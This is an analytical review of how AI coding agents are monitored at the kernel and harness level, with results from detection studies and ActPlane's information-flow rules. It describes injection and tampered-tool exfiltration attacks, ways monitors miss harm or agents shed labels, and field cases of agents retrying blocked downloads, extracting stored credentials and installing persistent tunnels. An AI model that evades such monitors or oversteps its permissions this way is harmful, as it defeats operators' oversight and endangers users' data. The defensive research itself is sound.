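Blocking a call can change what the agent does next, and so change the run the monitor has to classify. In a separate test of 389 tasks, Ray's strict monitor prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was in place. After a blocked call, the agent tried something else, which was sometimes worse. Error rates measured on unmonitored runs therefore may not hold once the monitor starts blocking calls.

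More capable models might also behave in ways that look more ordinary. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* offers some evidence for this in writing, where the estimated distance between GPT-2's text and human text fell as the model grew. To make the estimate possible, the researchers sorted all words and word fragments into five groups and compared only the groups. This could hide differences within each group, so the true distance may have fallen less, or not at all. The style of a text is also only weak evidence about an agent's pattern of system calls.

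Nobody can directly calculate the total variation distance between the records of harmful and harmless runs for a real coding agent, because there are too many possible records. Testing a detector gives a lower bound. If it catches 70% of harmful runs and flags 10% of harmless ones, the distance for those runs is at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. A detector that performs badly doesn't establish an upper bound, since someone may build a better one for the same record. To show that no detector could succeed, one has to examine the record itself, as with the two login checks, and establish that the harm doesn't change it.

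## Detecting harm from streams of kernel events

A system call that looks ordinary on its own can look strange next to the calls around it. A seccomp filter can't use this context, but a monitor that records the whole run can. It might record a process reading the test settings, contacting an unfamiliar address and then deleting its temporary files, each of which the policy allows. There is now some data on how often an AI agent's harmful runs stand out in this way.

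### Hooks that observe and hooks that can refuse

The audit system is one of several ways to collect kernel events on Linux. An administrator lists the system calls or files to watch, and the kernel logs each matching call. The log entry normally includes the process, the user, the file's path and whether the call succeeded.

Tracepoints are fixed places in the kernel's code, such as the start of each system call. A monitoring program can attach to one and receive data each time the kernel reaches it. A busy machine produces too many of these events to handle easily, so eBPF runs a small program at the tracepoint. This program can count events or discard uninteresting ones before they leave the kernel. If events still arrive faster than the monitor reads them, it misses some.

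Audit rules and ordinary tracepoints only observe operations. A monitor that relies on them can raise an alarm or kill the process, but the process may already have sent the data. An LSM hook can refuse the operation before it happens. eBPF programs can attach to tracepoints or LSM hooks, so a product that advertises "eBPF monitoring" may or may not be able to block operations.

| Source of events | When the monitor receives the event | Can it refuse the operation? |
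|---|---|---|
| Audit log | When the kernel logs the call | No |
| Tracepoint, with or without eBPF | As the kernel passes a fixed place in its code | No |
| LSM hook, with or without eBPF | Before the operation happens | Yes |

A check that can block an action has to run quickly and can use only events that have already happened. In the example above, it would have to allow or block the connection before the process deleted anything. A monitor that analyzes the log afterwards can use evidence from the whole run but can't undo it. Detecting harm afterwards may still be enough. If act C leaks a key, a prompt alarm gives the team a chance to replace it, and if the team learns of act D in time, it can remove the flawed login check before anyone relies on it.

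### Learning a program's normal behaviour

A monitor can use such a log to learn what a program normally does and then look for departures. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed this for system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). Their method needs no examples of attacks. It records the short patterns of calls that appear in normal runs, then counts unfamiliar patterns in a new run.

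A simplified version uses every sequence of three consecutive calls. Suppose the program's normal run is

```
open, read, write, close, open, read, close
```

This run contains five sequences, which become the list of normal behaviour:

```
open,  read,  write
read,  write, close
write, close, open
close, open,  read
open,  read,  close
```

In a later run, the program makes the calls open, read, connect, write, close. These form three sequences, and none is on the list:

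| Sequence in the new run | On the list? |
|---|---|
| open, read, connect | No |
| read, connect, write | No |
| connect, write, close | No |

All three sequences are unfamiliar, so the monitor would raise an alarm. If the program instead called open, read, write, close, both of its sequences would be on the list and the share of unfamiliar sequences would be zero. The share would be zero whatever text the program wrote, including either the correct or the flawed login check.

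Flagging unfamiliar system-call sequences suits a program with a narrow job, such as a mail server, but a coding agent's work varies too much. A short list of normal sequences will cause false alarms during ordinary work, and a list long enough to cover all that work will leave few sequences unfamiliar. Later research also showed that harmful runs can resemble normal ones closely enough to escape detection.

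### The Agent Cross-Layer Evidence study

The most thorough test on AI agents is in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Earlier systems had applied kernel events to agents, including ActPlane, which enforces rules about data flow, and AgentSight, which passes events to a language model. But nobody had published a set of sessions with both kernel and application records for comparing detectors. King and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, built one called Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE).

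ACE contains 4,047 sessions. In each one, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in Claude Code inside a fresh container. The tracing program strace logged 15 kinds of system call, averaging about 3,500 events per session. The researchers also kept each session's transcript and the descriptions of the tools the agent could use.

The sessions cover 17 threat models, each specifying how an attack reaches the agent and, usually, what it tries to do. Some attacks came from tampered versions of real third-party tools. Others came from a poisoned file, web page, memory file or retrieved document, or from the user's own prompt. The researchers sorted the attacks into 12 types by what a monitor could observe, then into seven broader families.

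They compared ten detectors:

- AdaBoost and XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees
- TabPFN and TabICL, which are general-purpose models for tables of numbers
- three Qwen3 language models that received instructions and 14 labelled example sessions
- three smaller language models that the researchers trained on ACE itself

Each detector ran on three views of the evidence. The application view contained the prompt, the transcript and the tool descriptions. The kernel view came from the system-call log, and the combined view included both.

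The tree and table models received only numbers, such as how many files a session opened or how many addresses it contacted. The language models received a text summary of the kernel log with similar counts, plus the network addresses and the names of temporary files. Both formats leave out much of the raw log, which kept up to 256 bytes of each text argument. The log would have held all 59 bytes of the flawed login check, but the detectors would have received little more than the number of writes.

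In the harder of two tests, the researchers left one family of attacks out of the training data and measured how well each detector recognised it. These are the average AUROCs over the seven families:

| Detector | Application | Kernel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
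| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on ACE | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ACE | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ACE | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Every detector scored higher with kernel evidence than with application evidence, and the best score, 0.922, came from kernel evidence alone. Adding application evidence to kernel evidence clearly raised the scores of four of the ten detectors and clearly lowered Llama's. For the other five, the difference was small enough to be chance. Scores were higher on attack families that the detectors had trained on or had examples of, and there all ten did best with both kinds of evidence, scoring between 0.831 and 0.994.

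Off-the-shelf rules did much worse. Falco is a widely used open-source program that checks kernel events against rules for suspicious behaviour. King and colleagues applied every default rule that their log could support and scored each session by how many different rules it triggered. The AUROC was 0.565 in the easier test and 0.572 in the harder one, little better than guessing. Falco flagged every session in ACE, harmful or not, when used in the normal way, where any triggered rule counts as an alarm.

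Falco's default rules are written for a server that does the same job for months, where programs rarely start a shell or create a hidden file. Claude Code routinely does both. The rule against unexpected shells fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of harmful ones. An administrator could turn off such rules, so the result is a fair criticism of the default settings, but not of rule-based monitoring in general.

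### Attacks that leave their traces in different places

The averages hide large differences between types of attack. King and colleagues broke down the results of the easier test by type and averaged them over the ten detectors:

| Type of attack | Application | Kernel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exfiltration via logging | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Retrieval reference injection | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
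| Preference manipulation | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In silent exfiltration via logging, a tampered tool does its advertised job but also reads credentials and copies them to a log. Neither step appears in the transcript, so the application record looks almost normal. Joos and Pradel found the same weakness in tool-call checks with their validate_patch tool. The kernel record includes the extra file operations, whatever the tool reports to the agent.

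Retrieval reference injection manipulates the agent through text in a document it retrieves. That text appears in the transcript, but the system calls are much like those of any other session in which an agent reads a document. The kernel score of 0.703 is better than chance but much lower than the application score.

Act C falls somewhere between the two. A secret leaves the project, but through a push the agent would make anyway, with no extra file or unusual destination. Act D has no counterpart among the 12 types. The nearest type involves writing something outside the task, whereas act D puts the flaw in an edit the user requested. High scores on ACE are therefore little evidence that a monitor would detect act D.

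The order of events mattered little in this data. King and colleagues trained a neural network, a modern relative of Forrest's method, to predict the next system call using only harmless sessions. It scored 0.517 on unseen families. Three other models that used the detailed event stream, one of which also took account of order, scored between 0.553 and 0.578. A language model given only the summary scored 0.836. A better way of using order may exist, but simple totals were far more useful here.

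### What counts as a harmful session

A detector's score depends on which sessions count as harmful. In ACE, a session counts only if the researchers planted an attack and a rule written for that attack then found its effect in the captured evidence. The whole set divides as follows:

| What happened | Sessions | How the main test treats them |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attack, effect found in the record | 1,358 | Harmful |
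| No attack | 1,225 | Harmless |
| Planted attack that the agent never triggered | 1,002 | Harmless |
| Agent used the planted material, but the rule found no effect | 396 | Left out |
| Type of attack that leaves no trace in either record | 66 | Harmless |

Treating untriggered attacks as harmless is reasonable. The last row is more of a problem because it includes tools that only return false information, which is almost purely content-level misuse. King and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks cannot be detected from either record and treat them as a limit of the study, but missing all of them does not lower a detector's score.

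The test therefore measures only how well detectors find attacks whose effects are visible in the record. It can't estimate what share of all harmful sessions have visible effects, and that share is the most important thing to know for permitted executions.

These results may also be partly circular, because the kernel log alone determined the label for 70 of the 141 attack designs. The detectors did not receive the labelling rules, but they used evidence from the same log. King and colleagues checked for this using 239 harmful sessions whose main effect appeared in the application record, sometimes alongside a kernel effect. The table models and the three trained language models still did better on unseen families with kernel evidence than with application evidence, so circular labels probably don't explain all of the advantage of kernel evidence.

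Adding the omitted sessions from the seven families to the harmful group lowered AUROC by at most 0.045, and Llama's best score fell from 0.922 to 0.898. So the results depend fairly little on the exact boundary of "effect found", at least among attacks that were supposed to leave a trace.

### How much the detectors learned about the test

Planted attacks can share details that real attacks would not. Llama's kernel summary included network addresses and temporary file names, some of which came from the researchers' own attack scripts. When the researchers replaced most of these names with placeholders and retrained the model, its score on unseen families fell from 0.922 to 0.759. When they hid the names only during testing, it fell to 0.620.

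Some of the difference may be genuine, because a real attacker's server address or hidden file can also be a useful clue. But AdaBoost and XGBoost, which never received names, scored 0.733 and 0.750 on the kernel view, and the two table models scored 0.777 and 0.764. A score around 0.75 therefore seems a better estimate of how well counts alone can detect new kinds of attack. That level of performance is useful, but far too low to identify most harmful sessions without many false alarms.

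The counts themselves suggest why. In the middle of the range, harmful and harmless sessions look almost the same:

| Events in a session | Median, harmless | Median, harmful | 99th percentile, harmless | 99th percentile, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program starts | 7 | 7 | 63 | 23,453 |
| Connections | 29 | 31 | 259 | 93,907 |
| Files opened | 633 | 674 | 7,652 | 235,186 |

The most extreme harmful sessions look very different from harmless ones. Many of these extremes probably come from the 109 harmful sessions in which an attack wastes resources by repeating an action thousands of times. Such attacks are easy to detect by counting. The similar medians show that a typical harmful session isn't conspicuous on any one of these measures, but the remaining harmful sessions may still be distinguishable, since a combination of ordinary counts can be unusual.

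Changing the agent can also make a detector perform worse. King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions using Mistral's Devstral 2 model with a small harness of their own, and used them to test detectors trained or prompted with Claude Code sessions. The families of attack stayed the same. XGBoost scored 0.842, Llama 0.849 and Qwen3-80B 0.998, but TabPFN scored only 0.662, mostly because of one input, the count of temporary files. Claude Code always creates some, while the new harness created none in 57% of sessions. A routine software update could conceivably cause a similar problem.

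Other features of the experiment limit how well the results apply to real work. The typical session lasted under nine seconds, and a long debugging session would probably vary much more. A dummy server answered all outside network traffic, so connections that would fail or behave differently in practice appeared to succeed. The detectors scored each session only after it ended, so the results don't show whether a monitor could intervene in time.

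### From AUROC to alarms

Someone who runs a monitor has to choose a score above which it raises an alarm. King and colleagues report what happens at particular thresholds for only part of ACE, the sessions with tampered third-party tools. These include 731 harmful sessions and 1,140 others. The detectors had trained on the same families of attack or received examples of them, so this is the easier test. The table gives the share of harmful sessions that each detector caught while keeping its false positive rate below a limit:

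| Detector | View | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Combined | 86.2% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| TabPFN | Combined | 85.6% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-80B | Combined | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ACE | Kernel | 82.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Qwen had a respectable AUROC of 0.835 on known families across the whole set, but it gave many sessions exactly the same score. No threshold could separate those sessions, so Qwen detected almost no harmful sessions when false positives were kept below 5%.

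The other three did very well. Llama's figures at the 5% limit imply a total variation distance of at least 0.94 between the harmful and harmless records in this subset, ignoring sampling error. The researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same sessions, so performance on new sessions would probably be a little worse. They give no comparable figures for unseen families, where a detector's performance matters most.

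As with the command-line classifiers, most alarms will be false if harm is rare enough. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions with a false positive rate of 1%. If $p$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{\text{FPR} \times (1-p)}{\text{TPR} \times p} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9999}{0.9 \times 0.0001} \approx 111.$$

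Out of a million sessions, 100 would be harmful, and the monitor would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 9,999 harmless ones. A company with 1,000 agent sessions a day would get about ten false alarms daily and one true alarm about every eleven days. Someone would have to investigate each alarm carefully, and people usually stop doing that when nearly every alarm is false.

The same arithmetic applies to the detectors in ACE. At the 1% false positive limit, Llama raised about 601 true alarms and 10 false ones, because so many of the test sessions were harmful. If only one session in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give 107 false alarms for every true one. A monitor that caught 90% of those harmful sessions would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% to raise only one false alarm per true one. ACE contains too few harmless sessions to measure a rate that low.

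Nobody knows the real share of harmful sessions, and it surely varies. If one in 100 were harmful, perhaps because an attacker was targeting the company, the hypothetical monitor would raise only 1.1 false alarms per true one. Even if only 0.01% were harmful, the monitor could be useful as a first filter. About 0.9% of the sessions it flagged would be harmful, so a slower or more expensive check could examine just the flagged 1% of sessions and still cover 90% of the harmful ones. This makes sense only if the second check uses information that the first one lacks.

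### Ordinary agents that trigger rules for intruders

Security companies have started to publish what their products record when customers use coding agents. Unlike ACE's evidence, this comes from real computers, but the companies choose what to publish and have products to sell. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes seven days of data from Windows machines in June 2026. The company's software monitors programs for behaviour typical of intruders. Some rules block the behaviour, while others silently record it.

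Sophos groups the rules that agents triggered according to the intruder's usual aim, and counts the machines affected. Among blocking rules, 56.2% of hits concerned access to credentials and 28.8% concerned ways of running code. Another 4.1% came from rules that stopped agents from running little-known programs, none of which appeared malicious. Among silent rules, the largest groups concerned evading detection (38.5%) and communicating with an outside controller (34.0%).

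One rule, which stops programs from decrypting the login data stored in a browser, accounted for 42.6% of the hits in the credentials group. Three others made up the rest, with 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%. Sophos doesn't give the number of machines or divide the hits by agent, so its figures can't establish how often an agent's session triggers a rule, or whether some agents are worse than others. It does describe individual cases:

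- Claude Code used an add-on for controlling a browser, which decrypted stored browser data in order to work.
- OpenAI's Codex tried to download the ordinary Python installer from Python's own website, using a built-in Windows tool that intruders also use. After a rule had blocked several attempts, it tried a second such tool, and another rule blocked that.
- Cursor, another coding agent, tried to add a script to the folder of programs that start with Windows. Sophos could not establish why.

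When one method failed, Codex tried another. Sophos notes that this used to be a good sign of a human intruder, because simple malware rarely does it. Coding agents do it all the time, so it is now a weaker sign of an attack. Sophos also adjusted an older rule that looks for an unusual way of writing commands, after it began to fire on code that agents had written.

Sophos thinks some rules should keep firing on agents because the behaviour is dangerous whoever is responsible. That seems right for stored passwords, since a user who asks an agent to test a website may not expect it to decrypt browser data, even if the agent means no harm. But this supports forbidding the action outright, as with act B, and such a ban doesn't require a monitor to work out the agent's purpose.

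The security company Elastic describes a harder case from a developer's Mac in July 2026. Elastic's software had flagged tunnelling and VPN programs for several days. On 23 July, Claude Code sessions with some approval prompts turned off sent a username and password to a temporary public web address and fetched figures on spending. They also opened a tunnel, which makes a program on the computer reachable from the internet, and then installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running after a restart.

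This could be an intruder setting up lasting access, or a developer who wanted to check a private dashboard from elsewhere and let the agent work out how. Elastic concludes that the data fit both explanations and that none of its rules alone covered the whole sequence. It advises analysts to piece the session together from several alarms and write down both explanations.

A rule for the whole sequence would save the analyst some work, but someone would still have to know whether the developer had asked for the tunnel to tell which explanation is true. Elastic found a similar problem with the Mac's password store. Claude Code reads its own login token from there, which its documentation describes as normal. On another machine, a Cursor session tried to extract other services' login data from that machine's store, and Elastic's software blocked it. A rule that treated all access to the store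 alike would get one of these cases wrong.

### Detecting that an agent is present

Sophos and Elastic knew which processes belonged to coding agents, but many companies don't, because employees install agents without telling anyone. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked whether process and network behaviour can at least reveal that an agent is running. They argue that every agent has a possible "behavioural twin", a program that does the same things but communicates with an ordinary service instead of a language model. A detector that ignores which service a program communicates with must treat the two alike, by the identical-record proof.

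Canale and Soulis tested the idea on one Windows computer with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, including three twins. One simple rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had a connection to port 443 and had started a shell. A second rule applied the same test to any program. They also built their own detector, which identifies the service at the other end of the connection and checks installed software and settings.

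| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter, connection and shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program, connection and shell | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 0 |

Each simple rule flagged all three twins and also npm install, which developers routinely use to add software libraries. The perfect score for Canale and Soulis's own detector is less impressive because they had fixed errors in it after earlier runs of the same test, and because two of the twelve agents turned up in only three of five runs. They say the test is too small to rank detectors, and they leave open whether a more sophisticated behavioural detector could do better, for example by using the timing between a model's response and the agent's next command.

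The detector takes periodic snapshots rather than recording a continuous stream of events, so it can miss agents that are active only briefly. In a separate test, it found an agent that connected to its model every ten seconds in 15 of 40 scans. A continuous event stream would have recorded every connection, but a monitor would still have to identify the service at the other end.

Knowing which service a process connects to solves the twin problem, because an agent and its twin differ in where they connect. It would also help detect a theft that sends data to an unfamiliar host, but not act C or act D.

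## Tracking data and order across events

Suppose a team tells its coding agent to run the tests before committing a change and to keep the data in one file off the network. A monitor that judges each event separately cannot enforce either instruction. The command "git commit" starts the same program with the same arguments whether or not the tests have run, so the monitor has to allow all such commits or none. It also has to allow all connections to the code host or none, because they look the same whether or not the process has read the protected file.

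To do better, the monitor has to keep a record of earlier events, as Schneider's two-state monitor recorded whether a program had read a file. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses eBPF to keep many such records inside the Linux kernel. The paper's tests on coding agents show in some detail what this kind of record-keeping can achieve.

### Rules about order

An ActPlane rule for a Python project could look like this:

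```
kill exec "git" "commit"
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
```

The rule ends any process that runs git commit, unless the test runner pytest has finished successfully since the last change to a Python file. (By convention, a program reports success with the exit code 0.) The kernel doesn't need a full history to apply this. It keeps track of one condition, which changes as events arrive:

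| Event | May the agent commit now? |
|---|---|
| The agent edits the login module | No |
| pytest runs and fails | No |
| pytest runs and succeeds | Yes |
| The agent edits the login module again | No |

Without the last line of the rule, one successful test run would permit every later commit in the session, however much the code had changed.

The kernel detects only that a program called pytest finished successfully, not what the tests checked. A login check that accepts expired passwords will pass the tests if none of them tries an expired password.

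ActPlane rules can have two effects besides "kill". "Block" uses an LSM hook to refuse an operation before it happens, while "notify" only sends the agent a message. "Kill" takes effect just after the operation, so the process has a brief chance to do something else before it is terminated. Each rule can also include a reason, such as "run the tests before committing", which the harness passes to the model.

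### How a label travels

Keeping a file's data off the network requires tracking the data itself, because it can move. One process might read the file and save part of it elsewhere, and another might then send the copy. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data according to its origin and restricting where labelled data may go.

Let $L(x)$ be the set of labels on a process or file $x$. The labels spread by three rules:

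$$
\begin{aligned}
p \text{ reads } f: \quad & L(p) \leftarrow L(p) \cup L(f) \\
p \text{ writes } f: \quad & L(f) \leftarrow L(f) \cup L(p) \\
p \text{ starts } c: \quad & L(c) \leftarrow L(p)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the administrator labels the project's test settings "secret" and forbids any process with that label to connect to the network. A run might then go as follows:

| Event | What the kernel does |
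|---|---|
| A Python process reads the test settings | Adds "secret" to the process |
| Python starts a helper program | Gives the helper the same label |
| The helper writes a report | Adds "secret" to the report |
| An unrelated process reads the report | Adds "secret" to that process |
| The unrelated process tries to connect to the code host | Refuses the connection |

The last process never opened the settings file, so a rule about that file alone would not have affected it. ActPlane stores an object's labels as bits in a 64-bit number, so it can combine two sets of labels with a single processor operation.

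A label means only that information from the source may have reached the object through operations that ActPlane observes. The process in the last row might have read only the report's title, but the kernel can't detect this because it tracks whole files and processes, not the bytes inside them.

### What projects ask of their agents

Zheng and colleagues also looked at how often projects need rules of this kind. Many teams keep a file of instructions for coding agents in their repository, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The researchers collected 84 such files from 64 popular repositories in May 2026 and divided them into 2,116 statements. They classed 1,361 of these as policies, meaning that the statement requires, forbids or sets conditions on something the agent does. They then sorted the policies by what a monitor would need in order to enforce them:

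| What enforcement requires | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| Inspecting the content of files | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| Matching one event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Remembering several events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

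ActPlane handles the last two groups, which together contain 607 policies, or 45% of the total. The largest group depends on what the agent writes, which seriously limits any monitor at this level. The percentages probably vary between kinds of software, and the researchers favoured recent projects that build AI agents. Language models did the sorting, although people checked a sample of 100 statements. Most of these policies concern tidy development rather than security, so the survey is only indirect evidence about harmful acts.

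Policies that require memory are a small group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one. They are also hard to turn into rules, because about 95% of them leave out some detail that the monitor needs, such as which command runs "all the tests". Someone has to read the project to find that detail, and Zheng and colleagues use an agent to do it. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote rules for all 607 policies for about three cents each, and ActPlane's compiler accepted every one after at most one retry. But a rule can compile without matching what the team intended, and mistakes in translating policies into rules later caused most of ActPlane's false alarms.

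ActPlane lets agents write their own rules. To limit the risk, it fixes some rules before the agent starts, and the agent can then add restrictions but not remove any. An agent under an attacker's influence might write useless rules, but the original ones would still apply.

### When labels spread too far

The three spreading rules only add labels. If a build tool reads one labelled file and then writes 200 others, all 200 gain the label, even if the tool never used the labelled data. Every program that later reads any of those files gains it too. Over time, the label may spread to most of the project. Researchers call this over-tainting, and in a system that blocks labelled processes, it gradually stops ordinary work.

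ContractWarden's no_egress setting works like the "secret" label but spreads even more readily. If a restricted process opens a file for writing, the file becomes restricted even if the process writes nothing. Cui and colleagues accept these extra restrictions because the approach misses fewer real flows and needs little memory.

An AI agent makes over-tainting worse because its harness has to receive the results of each command. A test runner that has read the settings normally sends its output to the harness through a pipe, a channel that connects one program's output to another's input. ContractWarden tracks pipes, so a harness running under the contract loses its network access once it reads the test results. If the language model is hosted elsewhere, the harness can no longer contact it, and the agent has to stop after its first test run, which makes it of little use. The restriction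 is still reasonable, because the test output could contain the key, and passing it to the model would send it over the network.

The same difficulty arises inside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model processes its input as one stream of text, which may combine material from several sources. A cautious monitor would give every output all the labels of everything the model had read. *AgentKernel* (2026) discusses two ways to label items in an agent's memory. The first gives every item from a session the strictest label in that session. The monitor then cannot miss a flow between those items, but soon everything has the same label and the labels stop being useful. The second labels each item according to the sources that support it. This is much more practical, but an attacker could write text that disguises where an item came from, making its label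 too lenient.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests a compromise in which a label includes an estimate of how much an output reveals about its source. A summary that mentions one harmless fact from a private document would then carry a weaker label than a copy of the document. The idea is attractive, but it is still a proposal for research. A poor estimate could release a short secret, such as a password, as easily as a harmless fact, because the secret also contains very little information.

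### Removing a label

The usual remedy for over-tainting is declassification, the authorised removal of a label. A company might label its salary records as private but allow a particular program to publish the average. The average is still derived from private records, so the private label on it is accurate, but the company has decided that this much disclosure is acceptable.

It matters who may make that decision, because an agent allowed to make it could escape its restrictions by declaring its data safe. In ActPlane, a rule's author can remove the rule's labels within their own part of the system, but an agent cannot remove labels that belong to rules fixed before it started. Cui and colleagues leave declassification out of ContractWarden and say that it should come from outside the task, for example through an independently authorised release.

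*SafeFlow* (2026) tracks labels between cooperating agents. It allows a blocked operation only if its rules establish that the task needs the operation and that the destination is authorised. A model may point to evidence, but its explanation cannot clear a label. This seems the right choice, because a model that has followed an injected instruction could well produce a convincing explanation for doing so.

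Zheng and colleagues mention another practical remedy, starting a fresh process without the old labels. This is reasonable if the new process also starts without the old data, but it would be unsafe if an agent could shed a label this way while keeping what it had learned. The paper does not explain how ActPlane distinguishes the two cases. None of the 607 translated policies used ActPlane's explicit declassification commands, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the lack of long sessions in their data. As a result, nobody has tested the commands on long sessions, where over-tainting would matter most. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), researchers still need to develop principled ways to relax labels.

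### ActPlane on 190 recorded runs

Zheng and colleagues' main experiment used 38 of the 607 policies, and 18 of those 38 required memory. For each policy, Codex wrote five short records of realistic coding work. Two came close to breaking the policy but obeyed it. The other three broke it through an ordinary tool call, a script the agent wrote first, or a supporting file that looked harmless. This gave 76 compliant records and 114 violations.

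The researchers replayed each run under a monitor, then let an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, make up to five more tool calls. They counted a run as correct if the monitor left a compliant agent alone, or if it caught a violation and the agent responded suitably. They compared ActPlane with three monitors that check tool calls. One asked a language model to approve each call, and another matched calls against fixed patterns. The third, FIDES, is an earlier information-flow system that attaches labels to data inside the harness. They also ran ActPlane with its explanations turned off.

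| Monitor | Violations handled correctly, out of 114 | Compliant runs left alone, out of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that approves calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Fixed patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane clearly did best. Because 60% of the runs were violations, a monitor that did nothing would score 40% overall by leaving all 76 compliant runs alone. One that flagged every run, with an explanation the agent always followed, would score 60%. The three tool-call monitors did very badly on this test, all scoring below 60%. The fixed patterns, for instance, interfered with 37% of compliant runs and dealt properly with only 33% of violations.

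The test was designed to be hard for them. They performed about as well as ActPlane on violations through ordinary tool calls, but almost always failed when a supporting file concealed the violation, because the forbidden operation then happened inside a program that the tool call had started. A kernel monitor observes that operation regardless of which program performs it. The result is good evidence that enforcement in the kernel covers more than enforcement in the harness, but weaker evidence of how often real agents break rules indirectly, since the researchers chose the mix of violations. The test also used FIDES to enforce a project's working practices, whereas its main purpose is to control how data moves between an agent's tools.

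ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, or about 24%. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of these errors. The kernel applied each rule as written, but the model that translated the team's instruction had made the rule match permitted actions too. Rules that were too narrow missed violations. When Zheng and colleagues showed the model what it had missed and let it revise its rules once, ActPlane correctly handled 26 of the 28 violations it had previously failed to handle correctly. They tested the revised rules on the same 28 runs, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. They also don't report whether the revisions caused more false alarms.

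### Catching a violation and changing the agent's behaviour

The figures for correct outcomes combine the monitor's detection of a violation with the agent's reaction to it. Separated, they look quite different:

| | Violations detected | Detected violations followed by a suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | 77.2% | 97.7% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 75.4% | 31.4% |

The explanations hardly affected detection but tripled the share of detected violations that ended well. An agent that receives only "operation not permitted" may assume that a file permission is wrong and try to fix it, whereas one that receives "run the tests first" knows what to do. Adding explanations is a simple and valuable improvement for a cooperative agent that has made a mistake. The experiment did not test agents that intend harm or follow an attacker's instructions, which might use the same explanations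 to choose a different approach.

The 97.7% figure probably also overstates how often agents complied. A language model judged the outcomes. For concealed violations, it was instructed to count a run as a success if the agent became aware of the violation and "may try to work toward compliance", even if the agent did not finish the task or keep running. This standard favours the version with explanations, because an agent is much more likely to become aware of a rule if it is told the rule.

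Turning off the explanations also reduced the false positives from 18 to 1, although the rules were the same. This is probably because many ActPlane rules only send a message. Across all 607 translated policies, 66% of the rule clauses were "notify", 29% were "block" and 5% were "kill". A message sent by mistake counts as a false positive, but a "notify" rule has no effect when messages are turned off. This would also explain part of the drop in suitable responses, because an agent can't respond to a message it never receives. Zheng and colleagues don't break down the 38 tested policies by effect, so it is unclear how much of the difference this accounts for.

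Some evidence suggests the judge was reliable. The researchers checked the cases it flagged as doubtful and 50 others chosen at random, and they agreed with its decision in every one. ActPlane also scored 77.4% when DeepSeek-Pro V4 replaced Qwen as both agent and judge. But in each version of the experiment, the same model served as both agent and judge, and a separate judge with a stricter standard would have been more convincing.

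### The safety tasks

A second experiment came closer to testing serious harm. It used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that each require an unsafe side effect, such as sending out credentials or tampering with financial records. Before each task, a model read the task description and wrote ActPlane rules, without access to the scoring program or earlier runs. The agent then attempted the task under those rules.

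Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of the 361 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of those 106 (74%). This is a good result for rules that nobody adjusted by hand, but the tasks helped, because most descriptions named the file, command or kind of destination involved. In 58 tasks, the description named nothing that the operating system could observe, and the model wrote no rules. If an agent caused harm while working on an innocent request, the rule writer would have much less information to work from.

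Zheng and colleagues sort the 28 failures, the part of the experiment most relevant to permitted executions, into three groups. In some, the harm was a message that left no trace in the operating system. In others, the agent wrote unsafe content into a file. In the rest, the harm happened inside another service, such as a database, through an operation that ActPlane's hooks did not cover. More hooks might fix the last group, but not the first two. ActPlane's guarantee explicitly excludes file contents, and it doesn't extend to recognising an equivalent operation by a program that the rules don't name.

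ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. Every task in the set asks for something unsafe, so this figure isn't a normal false positive rate.

Zheng and colleagues also looked at whether enforcement interferes with coding, using 21 tasks from the benchmark OctoBench that each had at least one requirement ActPlane could enforce. With enforcement, the agent's score rose by 9.9 points for carrying out the user's request and by 9.7 for implementation and testing, but by only 2.8 for following rules. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that the rules made the agent worse at its job.

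### What ActPlane costs to run

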